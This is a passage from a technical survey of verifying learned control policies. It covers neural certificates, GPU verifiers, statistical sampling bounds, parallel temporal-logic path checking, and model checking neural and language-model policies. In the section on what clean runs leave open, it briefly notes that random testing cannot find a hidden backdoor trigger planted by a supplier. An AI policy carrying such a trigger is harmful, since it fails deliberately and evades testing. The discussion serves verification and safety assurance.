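In the unmarked automaton state, the rank is always 4. If a person may block the robot forever, the robot can stay at (1,2) in the marked state, which would require 4 > 4. No ranking function exists then, because the property fails. If a person can block at most two moves in a row, the state has to include the number of blocks left, and three times the old rank plus that number is a valid ranking function. A block lowers this new rank by 1. A successful step lowers the tripled old rank by 3 and raises the number of blocks left by at most 2, so the new rank still falls.

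With a ranking function, an LTL checker only has to compare two numbers for each transition instead of searching for a cycle. A million processors could check a million transitions at once. The sequential part is finding the ranks, which for the toy robot means working backwards from the dock one step at a time.

Giacobbe and colleagues' method does not cover CTL, but a similar rule would prove recoverability. It would require every reachable state away from the dock to have at least one possible next state with a lower rank. The ranks in the table meet this condition even if people can block the robot forever, because an unblocked move always lowers the rank.

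When the environment is random, the conditions apply to averages. Suppose V is never negative, it is at least 1 at every collision, and its average value at the next step is never higher than its present value. Then the probability that a run ever collides is at most the value of V where the run starts. Abate lists rules of this kind for safety, reachability, recurrence and more general temporal properties.

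### The train-and-check loop

Engineers used to design certificates by hand, often from the physical energy of the system. In a neural proof, a neural network plays the part of the certificate, and a loop of training and checking finds its weights:

1. Sample states, or short runs, of the closed loop.
2. Train the network to meet the conditions at the samples, often adjusting the policy as well.
3. Check the conditions at every state in the region.
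4. If the check finds a counterexample, add it to the samples and go back to training.

Training may be as unreliable as it likes, because the proof rests only on the final check.

Sampling and checking are easy to parallelise, because the runs and the cells are independent. Training is only partly parallel. A GPU can process thousands of samples in one training step, but each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. The rounds of the loop must also run in sequence, because retraining uses the counterexamples found by the check. Extra machines can run the whole loop from several sets of random initial weights at once, which helps when training often gets stuck.

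Giacobbe and colleagues tested the loop on 194 tasks from ten families of digital circuits, using tiny networks with hidden layers of eight and five neurons. They checked the networks with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula about numbers true. They first converted each network to whole-number arithmetic, so the solver checked the exact function that serves as the proof, without the rounding problems of GPU verifiers.

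Given five hours per task, the neural method finished 180 tasks. The better of two commercial model checkers finished 156, and of the academic tools, nuXmv finished 117 and ABC finished 57. With a limit of eight minutes, the neural method would have matched nuXmv's total. It was slower on easy problems. In one family of tasks, the other tools took less than a second per task, while the neural method took a few minutes.

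None of this advantage came from parallel hardware. The machine had eight processor threads, but the SMT solver used only one core, and checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks. Only four tasks required retraining after a failed check, so the loop's sequential rounds added little time. A faster or more parallel solver would therefore shorten most of these proofs. The solver's query is a large disjunction over pairs of automaton states, so different cores could check different pairs. However, the circuits contained no learned policy. In a closed loop with one, the solver would have to handle the policy's network as well as the certificate's.

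### Lyapunov proofs on a neural network verifier

The SMT solver dReal was a common choice for verifying learned controllers for a long time. Yang and colleagues explain that such solvers work poorly when the formula combines a policy, the physics and a neural certificate. Mixed-integer solvers work better with networks but need piecewise-linear physics. α,β-CROWN can bound the whole combination on a GPU.

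Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, compared it with dReal on controllers in continuous time:

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | 10,000 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 430 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 410 |
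| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | no result | 76,443 s | – |

The α,β-CROWN times for two variables are all between 3 and 4 seconds, so much of that may be start-up time. The speed-ups also have several causes. Besides using bound propagation, the study introduced tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of common neurons and a way to avoid repeating the proof. Older methods found the largest provable region by trial and error, with a new proof for each candidate threshold. The new method shrinks the region whenever it finds a counterexample near the edge. It doesn't need to recheck the cells it has already settled, because the condition now has to hold on fewer states. This would help on any hardware, and the comparison doesn't separate it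 from the effect of the GPU.

Going from two variables to four raised the verification time from a few seconds to 21 hours. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six variables, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove the much weaker property that runs starting in a certain set never leave it. For a full three-dimensional drone, with twelve variables, the study reports more than a million sampled runs that all reached the goal, but no proof.

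The number of variables is only part of the explanation. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) also verified a controller for a pole on a cart, using the same verifier, in 2.7 seconds. They worked in discrete time, where the verifier compares V at two states. In continuous time it has to multiply the slope of V by the system's velocity, and products are hard to bound with straight lines. Their Lyapunov function was also a simple quadratic instead of a neural network, and the box they had to cover was about one three-thousandth the volume.

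A fast check is useful only if it tests the right conditions. The two-stage study found that two earlier methods did not ensure that the policy keeps the system at rest at the goal. In one published model, the policy's output there was 0.37 instead of the required 0. The goal is then not a resting point, so the certificate cannot prove that runs converge to it. Li and colleagues avoid this by building the correct output into the formula for the policy.

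### Growth with dimension

As a hypothetical example, suppose a verifier covers the region with a uniform grid, needs 100 cells along each axis, and can check 100 million cells per second. Six state variables give 10¹² cells, which take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Twelve variables give 10²⁴ cells, which take 10¹⁶ seconds, or more than 300 million years. With a million times as many processors, the verifier could handle only three more variables in the same time.

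The proof often has to cover more variables than the system's physical state. Li and colleagues add disturbances as extra axes of the box. A policy that receives only sensor readings has to estimate the rest of the state, and the proof then needs an axis for the error in each estimate.

Adaptive splitting reduces this growth by using small cells only where the condition is hard to prove. For the docking robot, suppose V is the distance from the dock and the crude verifier has to show that V falls at every step. For a cell from a to b metres, the largest computed distance after the step is b − a/2. This has to be less than a, the smallest distance before the step, so b must be less than 1.5a. The cells have to be tiny near the dock, but each can be almost 1.5 times as wide as the one before it. Eighteen cells are enough to cover the range from 1 centimetre to 11 metres. A uniform grid would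 need about 2,200, because every cell would have to be as narrow as the one nearest the dock.

No finite number of these cells reaches the dock itself. The two-stage study therefore leaves out a small set around the goal and proves that every run from the larger region enters this set and stays there. In its examples, this set is less than 0.1% of the certified region.

Training the network for verifiability speeds up verification further. Ordinary training on counterexamples makes V fall at individual points, but the verifier uses bounds over whole cells, and these can remain loose. Shi and colleagues train on the bounds, which they can do because the bounds come from the same matrix arithmetic as the network's output. After each pass through the training cells, they split those whose bounds still fail, along the axis that helps most. The verifier then starts from the resulting cells instead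 of the whole box. The table compares their verification times with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained on counterexamples.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Cells visited by the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 17,940 |
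| Drone taking off and landing | 6 | – | 16 s | 41 million |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154 million |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion |

The proof for the six-variable quadrotor used 154 million cells, compared with a trillion in the invented grid. That is equivalent to about 23 cells per axis, and the eight-variable proof used the equivalent of about 15. One reason the six-variable proof needed fewer cells than the invented grid is that V is below the threshold ρ in only about 1% of the box. In the rest, the verifier only has to show that V is at least ρ, and large cells are often enough for that. Both proofs ran slower than the invented example assumed, at roughly three million cells per second for six variables and one million for eight.

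Without the cells reused from training, the verifier had not finished the eight-variable proof after 12 hours. By the end of training, 94% of the 20 million cells passed, and the remaining 6% needed more than 2,000 further cells each on average. The gain from certified training probably varies a good deal, because Li and colleagues report only a factor of five for a planar quadrotor in their tutorial. The certified regions are also small. In the eight-variable case, the region covers about 0.1% of a box that extends only 10 centimetres above and below the hovering height, although it is 164 times as large as the one Yang and colleagues certified.

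Certified training also moves work from a stage that parallelises easily to one that doesn't. For the eight-variable quadrotor, Yang and colleagues' method took 7.5 minutes to train and 8.9 hours to check, while Shi and colleagues' certified training took 2 hours to train and 0.8 hours to check. Certified training was about three times as fast overall on the hardware they used. But if extra GPUs sped up only the checks, and did so in proportion to their number, Yang and colleagues' method would finish first with five times the hardware. With unlimited hardware, it would take 7.5 minutes, against 2 hours for certified training. More GPUs could also speed up certified training, since each step processes 30,000 cells, but its steps, which can number up to 15,000, must still run one after another.

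### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. The counterexample that sends the loop back to training is a state where the proposed function breaks its condition. That state need not be a collision, and it may be one that no run ever reaches. For example, the toy robot satisfies GF dock from (0,2) if nobody blocks it, but no ranking function exists for all twelve of its states, because a robot in (1,0) waits there forever. The proof works only after someone has shown that the robot never gets to (1,0).

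Training can also fail to produce a valid certificate. The neural method of Giacobbe and colleagues solved none of the ten tasks in one family of circuits, a video controller, because training never reached a function that met the conditions even on the samples. The better commercial tool proved all ten, so certificates existed. The cause of failure is less clear for the twelve-variable drone. The two-stage study still found points where its Lyapunov function broke the condition, even after long retraining, although every sampled run reached the goal. The controller may well be stable and provable with a different certificate, or it may fail on rare runs outside the sample.

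Abate notes that many proof rules are sufficient but not necessary, so a property may hold even when no function meets the rule's conditions. Even where a rule guarantees that a certificate exists, the certificate may be too large to find. Proving that a concurrent program is safe is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking a given barrier function involves only single steps of the program and is in co-NP if the function is easy to compute. If every safe program had a barrier function of modest size, guessing one and checking it would settle every problem in PSPACE. Theorists believe this is impossible, so some safe programs probably have only enormous certificates, which a small network could not represent however long it was trained.

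## Sampled runs and statistical guarantees

An engineer who hasn't found a proof can still simulate the closed loop many times, check each run against the formula and count the failures. Statistical model checking does this with a stated error and confidence. The runs are independent, so any number of processors can share them. The result is an estimate of how often the policy fails, which is weaker than a guarantee that it never does.

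### Checking one run

Suppose a robot has to stay near a person until the person is safe, written near U safe. In a run of five steps, the robot is near at every step except step 3, and the person is safe only at step 5. The usual method works backwards from the last step. At each step, the formula holds if the person is safe now, or if the robot is near now and the formula holds at the next step. It therefore holds at steps 5 and 4 and fails at steps 3, 2 and 1. For a formula with m operators and a run of T steps, this takes about m·T operations, and no step can be evaluated until the one after it has been.

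A parallel checker can cut the run into pieces and work out two truth values for each. A is true if the robot is near throughout the piece. C is true if the formula, starting from the first step of the piece, comes true within it. Two neighbouring pieces combine as follows:

A = A₁ and A₂
C = C₁ or (A₁ and C₂)

Steps 1 to 3 make A₁ and C₁ false, and steps 4 and 5 make A₂ and C₂ true, so C is false for the whole run. Processors can combine the pieces in pairs, as they do when adding up a list. The depth for one operator is then about log₂ T, and the work still grows linearly.

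*ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) applies this idea to signal temporal logic, with minimum and maximum in place of "and" and "or". The result is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula, and its size gives the margin. On an RTX 5090 GPU, the program evaluated an "until" formula at every one of 2.1 million steps in under 0.1 milliseconds. An earlier tool, *STLCG++* (2025), also avoids the backward walk, but it lays out every candidate in large arrays, which for "until" can grow with the cube of the run's length. For a 300-step run in one of Alcan's tests, such an array took 259 megabytes, while each result of a ScanSTL pass took 10 kilobytes. Reachability involved the same trade-off between depth and work, and no known method keeps both low for general graphs, but one does for a single run, which is a much simpler graph.

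### Long formulas

Evaluating the operators one after another gives a depth of about m·log₂ T. That depth is acceptable for a requirement of 17 symbols, but it doesn't show that path checking is in NC when the formula may be as long as the run. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012) proved that result in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Past and Bounds*. By contrast, CTL model checking on a state graph is P-complete when the formula can grow.

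Their algorithm first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to basic facts. It then unrolls the formula over the run, using the same rule as the backward walk, to produce a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Evaluating such circuits is P-complete in general, but fast parallel algorithms exist for planar ones, which can be drawn without crossing wires. Each ordinary LTL operator on its own gives a planar circuit, but a formula that combines several may not. For example, the circuit for ((a U b) U (c U d)) U e is already non-planar on a run of five steps.

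Kuhtz and Finkbeiner's algorithm therefore treats the formula as a tree, with the basic facts as leaves, and shrinks it while keeping every circuit planar. For example, in p U q, q might be a basic fact and p a long subformula that the algorithm hasn't evaluated. The formula p U q is true wherever q is true, and elsewhere it equals "p now, and p U q at the next step". This gives a small planar circuit that turns the values of p into the values of p U q, and the algorithm can build it before evaluating p. It then removes q and the operator from the tree and attaches the circuit to the branch above p.

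Each round removes about half of the leaves, because a leaf can be removed before its sibling has been evaluated. A formula with 1,024 leaves takes ten rounds, whereas evaluating a deeply nested formula of that size from the inside out could take over a thousand.

This puts path checking in the class AC¹(logDCFL). AC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve if each gate may have any number of inputs. The term in brackets stands for a subroutine, used here to evaluate planar circuits, that also needs only logarithmic depth. The total depth is therefore at most about the square of the logarithm of the input size.

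The best known lower bound is NC¹, which allows logarithmic depth with two-input gates. It holds because path checking includes evaluating a Boolean expression. Ignoring constant factors, the true depth for an input of a million symbols could be anywhere from 20 to 400. Bundala and Ouaknine (2013), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, reported no progress on the lower bound in ten years. They also found that the upper bound is hard to improve because a better algorithm would also evaluate a certain family of planar circuits faster than any known method. *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (2014) gives the same two bounds, and the gap still appears to be open.

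Bundala and Ouaknine extended the upper bound to metric temporal logic, which adds time limits such as "within 50 seconds". But the bound depends on the details of the logic. Path checking becomes P-complete if "exclusive or" is added to LTL, and drops to AC¹ if LTL is limited to X, F and G, without "until". Path checking for metric temporal logic also becomes P-complete if the numbers attached to the steps don't have to increase as clock times do.

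Faster checking does little to speed up statistical model checking, because producing a run takes far longer than checking it. If a simulator needs 10 microseconds per step, 2.1 million steps take 21 seconds, about 200,000 times as long as Alcan's check, and the simulator has to compute those steps in order. Fast checking helps when a program evaluates one formula repeatedly, as in planning. Alcan's program repaired faulty 500-step plans for a simulated robot dog in about 7 milliseconds, compared with 11 seconds for a tool that works backwards through the steps.

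### How many runs are enough

Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails, and let an engineer simulate N independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the observed share of failures differs from p by more than ε. That chance is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting it equal to δ, the accepted risk of a wrong answer, and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

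An error of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence requires about 38,000 runs, which is ln(2,000), or about 7.6, divided by 0.0002. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% instead less than doubles the number.

The formula doesn't include the number of states or the size of the network. In the version of the toy robot whose blocked moves use battery, the exact chance of getting home from (1,2) was 0.819. With 38,000 runs, the estimate would almost certainly lie between 0.809 and 0.829. Sampling isn't worthwhile for this robot, because four equations give the exact answer. But ten such robots have 62 billion joint states, and 38,000 runs are still enough for the same accuracy. Li and colleagues, whose tool Tessa computes exact probabilities, describe sampling as trading accuracy for feasibility.

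An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful if the policy should fail less than once in a million runs. A sharper bound applies when no run fails. A policy with failure rate p gets through N runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. So after N clean runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For the twelve-variable drone with a million clean runs but no proof, that means a failure rate below about three in a million, provided the runs were a random sample of the conditions that matter.

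Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If each run has 600 decisions and the policy has a million weights, each decision takes about two million operations. Evaluating the network alone then takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 100 hours on a GPU that sustains 10 trillion per second and one hour on a hundred such GPUs. With enough processors, the whole test would take about as long as its slowest run plus 32 rounds of additions to combine the results. A million times as many processors can therefore rule out failure rates a million times smaller in the same time, whereas they let a state-graph search handle only 20 more bits of state.

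Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a robot fails only if a person blocks nine moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, which happens once in a billion attempts. The engineer can simulate a person who blocks half of all moves, so that one attempt in 512 fails, and count each failure as 0.2⁹ of a failure to correct for the change. A hundred thousand attempts then produce about 195 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15%. But the engineer has to know beforehand which events lead to failure, and a failure with some other cause may stay as rare as before.

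### Measured speed on a GPU

*GPU Accelerating Statistical Model Checking for Extended Timed Automata* (Bak, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compares an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 96 CPU cores for checking timed automata, which are state graphs with clocks. Each test used 16,384 runs, one per GPU thread, which gives an error of about 1.1 percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Model | 96 CPU cores | GPU | Speed-up from the GPU |
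|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 5,000 components | 375 s | 137 s | 2.73 |
| Aloha radio protocol, 500 components | 1,306 s | 644 s | 2.03 |
| Epidemic, small model | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | 1.37 |
| Fischer mutual exclusion, 500 components | 484 s | 477 s | 1.02 |
| CSMA radio protocol, 100 components | 84 s | 196 s | 0.43 |
| Firewire | 0.21 s | 0.81 s | 0.26 |
| Bluetooth | 0.13 s | 0.74 s | 0.18 |

The runs parallelize very well across CPU cores. In a separate measurement, the small epidemic model took 264 seconds on one core and 3.8 seconds on 96, a 70-fold speed-up. The GPU loses time when runs in the same warp take different execution paths. In some models, a thread draws random delays until one is allowed, and the whole warp waits for the thread that needs the most draws. One unusually long run can also hold up the rest of its warp. The Firewire and Bluetooth jobs are so short that fixed start-up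 time probably matters too.

Parallel sampling can also bias the result. Suppose 10% of runs crash after one second of computing, the rest finish safely after ten, and a thousand processors start one run each. The first hundred or so results are all crashes, so an engineer who stops at fifty would conclude that the policy always crashes. Bak and colleagues avoid this by giving every thread a fixed number of runs and waiting for all of them, which leaves some threads idle. Waiting is less attractive in a sequential test, which saves work by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Checking & Distributing Statistical Model Checking*, by Bulychev, David and colleagues, gives an algorithm that spreads such tests over many machines without the bias.

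None of the seven models contains a neural network. A learned policy should suit a GPU better, because every run evaluates the same network and a batch of runs can be computed as one large matrix product. The physics may still diverge between runs, for instance when one simulated robot touches a wall and another doesn't.

### Sampling learned policies

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained neural policies that see only part of the state, then extracted small finite-state controllers from them. It ran the neural policies in 512 parallel copies of the environment for 600 steps, usually for more than 2,000 runs in total, and counted unfinished runs as failures. With 2,000 runs, an estimated probability has an error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence. For the extracted controllers, which are small enough to verify,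 the sampled values were close to the verified ones.

Sampling suits policies with memory, because verifiers produce loose bounds when they allow for too many memory states. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) runs the trained policy to find which memory states arise, then estimates, with a stated error, how likely the policy is to misbehave.

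*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds sampling into training. The method trains a policy on a small region of initial states, then tests it on fresh random runs. If any runs fail, it adds them to the training set and resumes training. If none fail, it enlarges the region. The final region was 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified one for a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume and the systems have the usual four and twelve state variables, both regions are only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. Part of the gain also comes from accepting a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a mathematical proof.

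Any procedure that tests policies until one passes must correct for the repeated tests. A policy just above the permitted failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, so among twenty such policies the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the accepted risk of a false pass in each test by twenty keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, and only doubles the number of runs per test.

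### What clean runs leave open

Clean runs put a statistical upper bound on how often failures happen under the sampled conditions, but some run may still fail. That possibility matters most when someone wants the policy to fail. If a supplier has hidden a trigger that responds only to one particular 64-bit pattern in the sensor readings, 3 billion random runs have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it.

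Every simulated run also ends. On a finite run, GF dock holds exactly when the robot is at the dock at the last step, so checking it gives the engineer almost no information about whether the robot keeps returning. Recoverability, AG EF dock, isn't a property of single runs. For safety, 300,000 clean one-minute runs limit the chance of a collision to about one in 100,000 per minute. If the true rate were that high and stayed constant, the chance of a collision within a year of continuous operation would be 99.5%. The rate may not be constant, because a policy with memory might start to fail only after an hour. The toy robot's policy has no memory, so each return to the dock with a full battery starts a fresh, independent trip. A bound for one trip therefore extends to a thousand trips by multiplication, but no bound above zero extends to an unlimited number of trips.

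Sampling needs a probability for everything that the policy doesn't control. Bak and colleagues' original timed automata leave some choices open, and their simulator has to make these at random. For the toy robot whose blocked moves use battery, the result depends on the probability chosen. Starting from (1,2), the robot ends up stranded 18% of the time if the person blocks each move with probability 0.1, and 45% of the time if the probability is 0.3. A person who is trying to strand it always succeeds. More runs at 0.1 would make the 18% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how often the robot is stranded when the person behaves differently.

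The simulator can also be wrong in other ways. Suppose that one real run in 10,000 involves a wet floor, which the simulator leaves out, and the robot always crashes on it. About 30,000 simulated runs without a crash already lower the statistical bound on the crash rate to one in 10,000. Extra processors can lower the bound further, but it will then be below the real robot's crash rate. Curcio and colleagues tested their policies on a physical cart and quadrotor, and found that policies with larger verified regions transferred better. That is useful evidence about the simulator, but physical trials are slow to collect, and faster computers don't speed them up. Sixty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

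### When proof is out of reach

For many learned systems, sampling is the only way to get any guarantee. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call formal verification of temporal formulas intractable for high-dimensional systems and long horizons, but they also stress that testing alone can't rule out rare failures. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how rare the failures have to be.

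Sampling scales to large networks. A policy with 7 billion parameters, the size of OpenVLA, might need about 4 trillion operations per action if it reads a few hundred image and text tokens each time. At 600 actions per run, 38,000 runs take roughly 10²⁰ operations. Not counting the simulator, a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 11 days, and a hundred such GPUs would need under three hours. No verifier described so far could prove a temporal property of such a policy running in closed loop.

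A sampled run also uses the deployed program, rounding errors included, so it avoids the mismatch between real-number proofs and floating-point networks. The simulator doesn't have to be simple enough for a verifier to bound. Closed-loop proofs also depend on a model of the world, but they cover every disturbance within the stated limits, including those an opponent would choose.

Sampling is a reasonable basis for deployment when nobody is trying to make the policy fail and occasional failures are tolerable, as with a delivery robot that sometimes needs a push back to its dock. When a collision could kill someone, the permitted collision rate may be far smaller than the error from the simulator's inaccuracies, which more runs can't reduce. The engineer then needs a proof for at least part of the system, or a simple mechanism outside the network, such as an emergency brake, that keeps the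 network's failures from doing harm.

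## Checking large policies by querying them state by state

Sampling works for networks of any size because it runs the policy without analysing its weights. A proof can do the same if the environment has a finite number of states. An engineer runs the policy once in every state that the closed loop can reach, records its actions, and passes the resulting state graph to a model checker. The size of the network then affects only how long each query takes.

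### Building the graph

The construction starts from a model of the environment that gives the possible next states for each state and action:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list and run the policy on it to get an action.
3. Add a transition to every state that this action can lead to, and put any new states on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty, then model-check the graph.

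Suppose first that the toy robot has no fixed policy. While it has charge, it may drive left or right, lift a box at the shelf, or recharge its battery at the dock. From (0,2) it can reach nine of the twelve states, through 24 transitions. Two of the nine are collisions, and in a third, (2,0), the robot is stranded at the shelf.

With the original policy, the construction takes only six queries, one for each state of the delivery cycle, and the graph has ten transitions. The policy also has an action for (3,2), but the construction never queries it because the robot never reaches that state.

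These queries have to run one after another, like the rounds of the earlier search of this graph. In a wider graph, a GPU can run the policy on all the new states from one round of a breadth-first search as a single batch. Suppose the search finds N states in R rounds, a query takes t seconds, and the hardware can run p queries at once. The queries then take at most

N·t/p + R·t.

If the rounds are large, the first term dominates, and the total time is roughly the number of reachable states times the inference time, divided by the parallel capacity.

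Querying a small network with a million weights on ten million states takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would finish in two seconds. A language model with 7 billion parameters and a 300-token prompt needs about 4.2 trillion operations per query. At 100 trillion operations per second, ten million queries take almost five days on one GPU and 70 minutes on a hundred. Most of the prompt explains the task and is the same for every state, so a server can process that part once and reuse the result. If only the last 20 tokens differ, the hundred GPUs need about five minutes.

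Checking takes even longer if the model reasons before each action. If it writes 2,000 tokens each time, the hundred GPUs need at least eight hours. The model also has to generate the tokens of an answer one after another, so at 50 tokens per second an answer takes 40 seconds, however many GPUs are free. This adds only a few minutes to a search with five rounds, but 4.6 days to one with 10,000.

### Measured times for trained networks

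*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that builds such graphs and passes them to the model checker Storm. Their collision-avoidance model has an agent and two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Fixing the policy reduced the transitions to 29 million, which Storm could handle. But the number of states fell only from 1.08 million to exactly 1 million, one for every combination of the three positions. The policy controls only the agent, so fixing it can't rule out any positions of the obstacles.

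Later studies applied the method to other kinds of policy. Gross (2026), in a case study also titled *COOL-MC*, trained a network to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. With invented deterioration rates, the chance that a bridge would fail within 20 years was 3.5%, although the best possible policy would have avoided failure altogether. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, combined several policies into one by recording in the state whose turn it is. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, covered policies that choose actions at random. The table gives one or two results from each study.

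| Model | States without the policy | States with it | Transitions with it | Total time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 s | 53 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 4,223 s | 420 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 s | 545 |
| End of a Pokémon battle, two policies | – | 6,720 | 40,315 | 401 s | 17 |
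| Climbing game, random choices | 40,960 | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1,313 s | 31 |
| Small collision avoidance, random choices | 15,625 | 15,625 | 892,165 | 1,325 s | 12 |

These rates are far below the 144 million states per second that GPUexplore reached on models without a network. Almost all of the time goes into querying the policy and processing its outputs. In the climbing game, Storm built and checked the same 40,960 states in 0.4 seconds without querying a policy, which suggests that the policy accounted for more than 99.9% of the 1,313 seconds.

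Most of that time probably goes to the software around the network, which has to convert each state into an input, call the network and add the transitions. The network's arithmetic probably takes very little of it. The bridge policy has about 800,000 weights, so its 27,856 queries need some 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, which would take five milliseconds on a GPU that sustains 10 trillion per second. The run took 51 seconds. Network size also fails to explain the differences between models. The small collision-avoidance policy took over twice as long per state as the climbing policy, even though it has 64 neurons per layer and the climbing policy has 1,024. Gross's pseudocode follows one path at a time and queries one state at a time, so it never has a batch to send to a GPU. A breadth-first version could query states in batches and be much faster, without any new theory.

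Once queries were batched, other limits would soon matter. On the 11 × 11 grid, building the graph took 3,909 seconds and checking it took 314, so even instant queries would make the whole job at most 13 times as fast. A larger speedup would also require a faster checker, such as one that runs value iteration on a GPU. On a 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC built a graph of 3 million states and 89 million transitions in under two hours, but the check then failed on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The run on the full Pokémon battle had not finished after 24 hours.

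The method loses much of its advantage when the policy makes random choices, because the graph then needs a transition for every action the policy might take. If the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain cell with probability 0.2, that transition gets a probability of 0.06. Networks of this kind usually give every action a nonzero probability. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the graph had as many states as the model without a policy. Following only the most likely action is faster but can give the wrong answer. In the climbing game, it gave a collision probability of 0, but the probability under the policy's actual random choices was 1.

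### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC to language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. One program turns each state into a prompt, and another extracts an action from the reply. They tested five small open models. In one task, an agent must cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole. Four of the models fell in with probability at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but its graph had only four states and the goal is six moves from the start, so it never reached the goal either.

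Current models would probably choose better actions, but the time per query would still be a problem. The largest graph had 691 states and took 678 seconds on a laptop processor, about one second per state. At that pace, ten million states would take almost four months. The smallest model, which reasons before it answers, took over four hours on the 17 states of the frozen lake, or 15 minutes per state. On a stock-trading task it exceeded the five-hour limit. Gross and colleagues report that inference took up most of the running time but don't give the exact share.

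The proof holds only if the model always gives the same action for the same state. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to ensure this, but a different batch size can still change the rounding errors and therefore the next token. An engineer can avoid the problem by saving the actions in a table and deploying the table instead of the model, so that the proof covers exactly the policy that runs. Ten million actions at one byte each take up only 10 megabytes.

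*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes another way to take the language model out of the closed loop. The model reads a description of the environment and the formula, then writes the weights of a small network directly, with no training. COOL-MC verifies the network and, if it fails, sends the result back to the model for another attempt. In all 18 runs, which covered two language models and three environments, the final network achieved the best possible probability. Runs averaged between one and eight model calls, depending on the model and environment, even though the largest environment had 14,551 states. The guarantee applies only to the finished network, not to the language model that wrote it.

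The same study shows why checking actions one by one isn't enough. A taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although only 38% of its actions across all states were optimal. A round of corrections raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement dropped to 0. This can happen because only actions in states the taxi reaches affect the result, and a single bad action on its route can make every run fail. Model checking revealed the error, and another round of corrections fixed it.

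A proof for one task may not extend to a slightly longer one. Six networks in the study always completed two jobs, but two of them never completed a third job.

### When the transcript is part of the state

All of these proofs assume that the policy's action depends only on the modelled state. Otherwise, one query per state isn't enough, because the policy may act differently the next time it reaches that state.

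Most language-model agents break this assumption because they read a transcript of their instructions, earlier actions and tool outputs. Two visits to the same place count as different states if their transcripts differ. A transcript of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible values.

Most of these transcripts could never occur, so the reachable graph is much smaller, but it still grows exponentially. Suppose a language model drives the toy robot, always gives the same reply to the same transcript, and learns after each move whether a person blocked it. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible transcripts after 20 moves and about a trillion after 40, although the robot itself has at most twelve states. A million times as many processors would extend the proof by only 20 moves. If the model chose its tokens at random, there would be many more transcripts.

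A growing transcript also never returns to an earlier value, so the state graph is never complete. A partial graph can prove that the robot avoids the wall for 20 moves, but not that it always will. Setting a maximum transcript length makes the graph finite, but still far too large to build.

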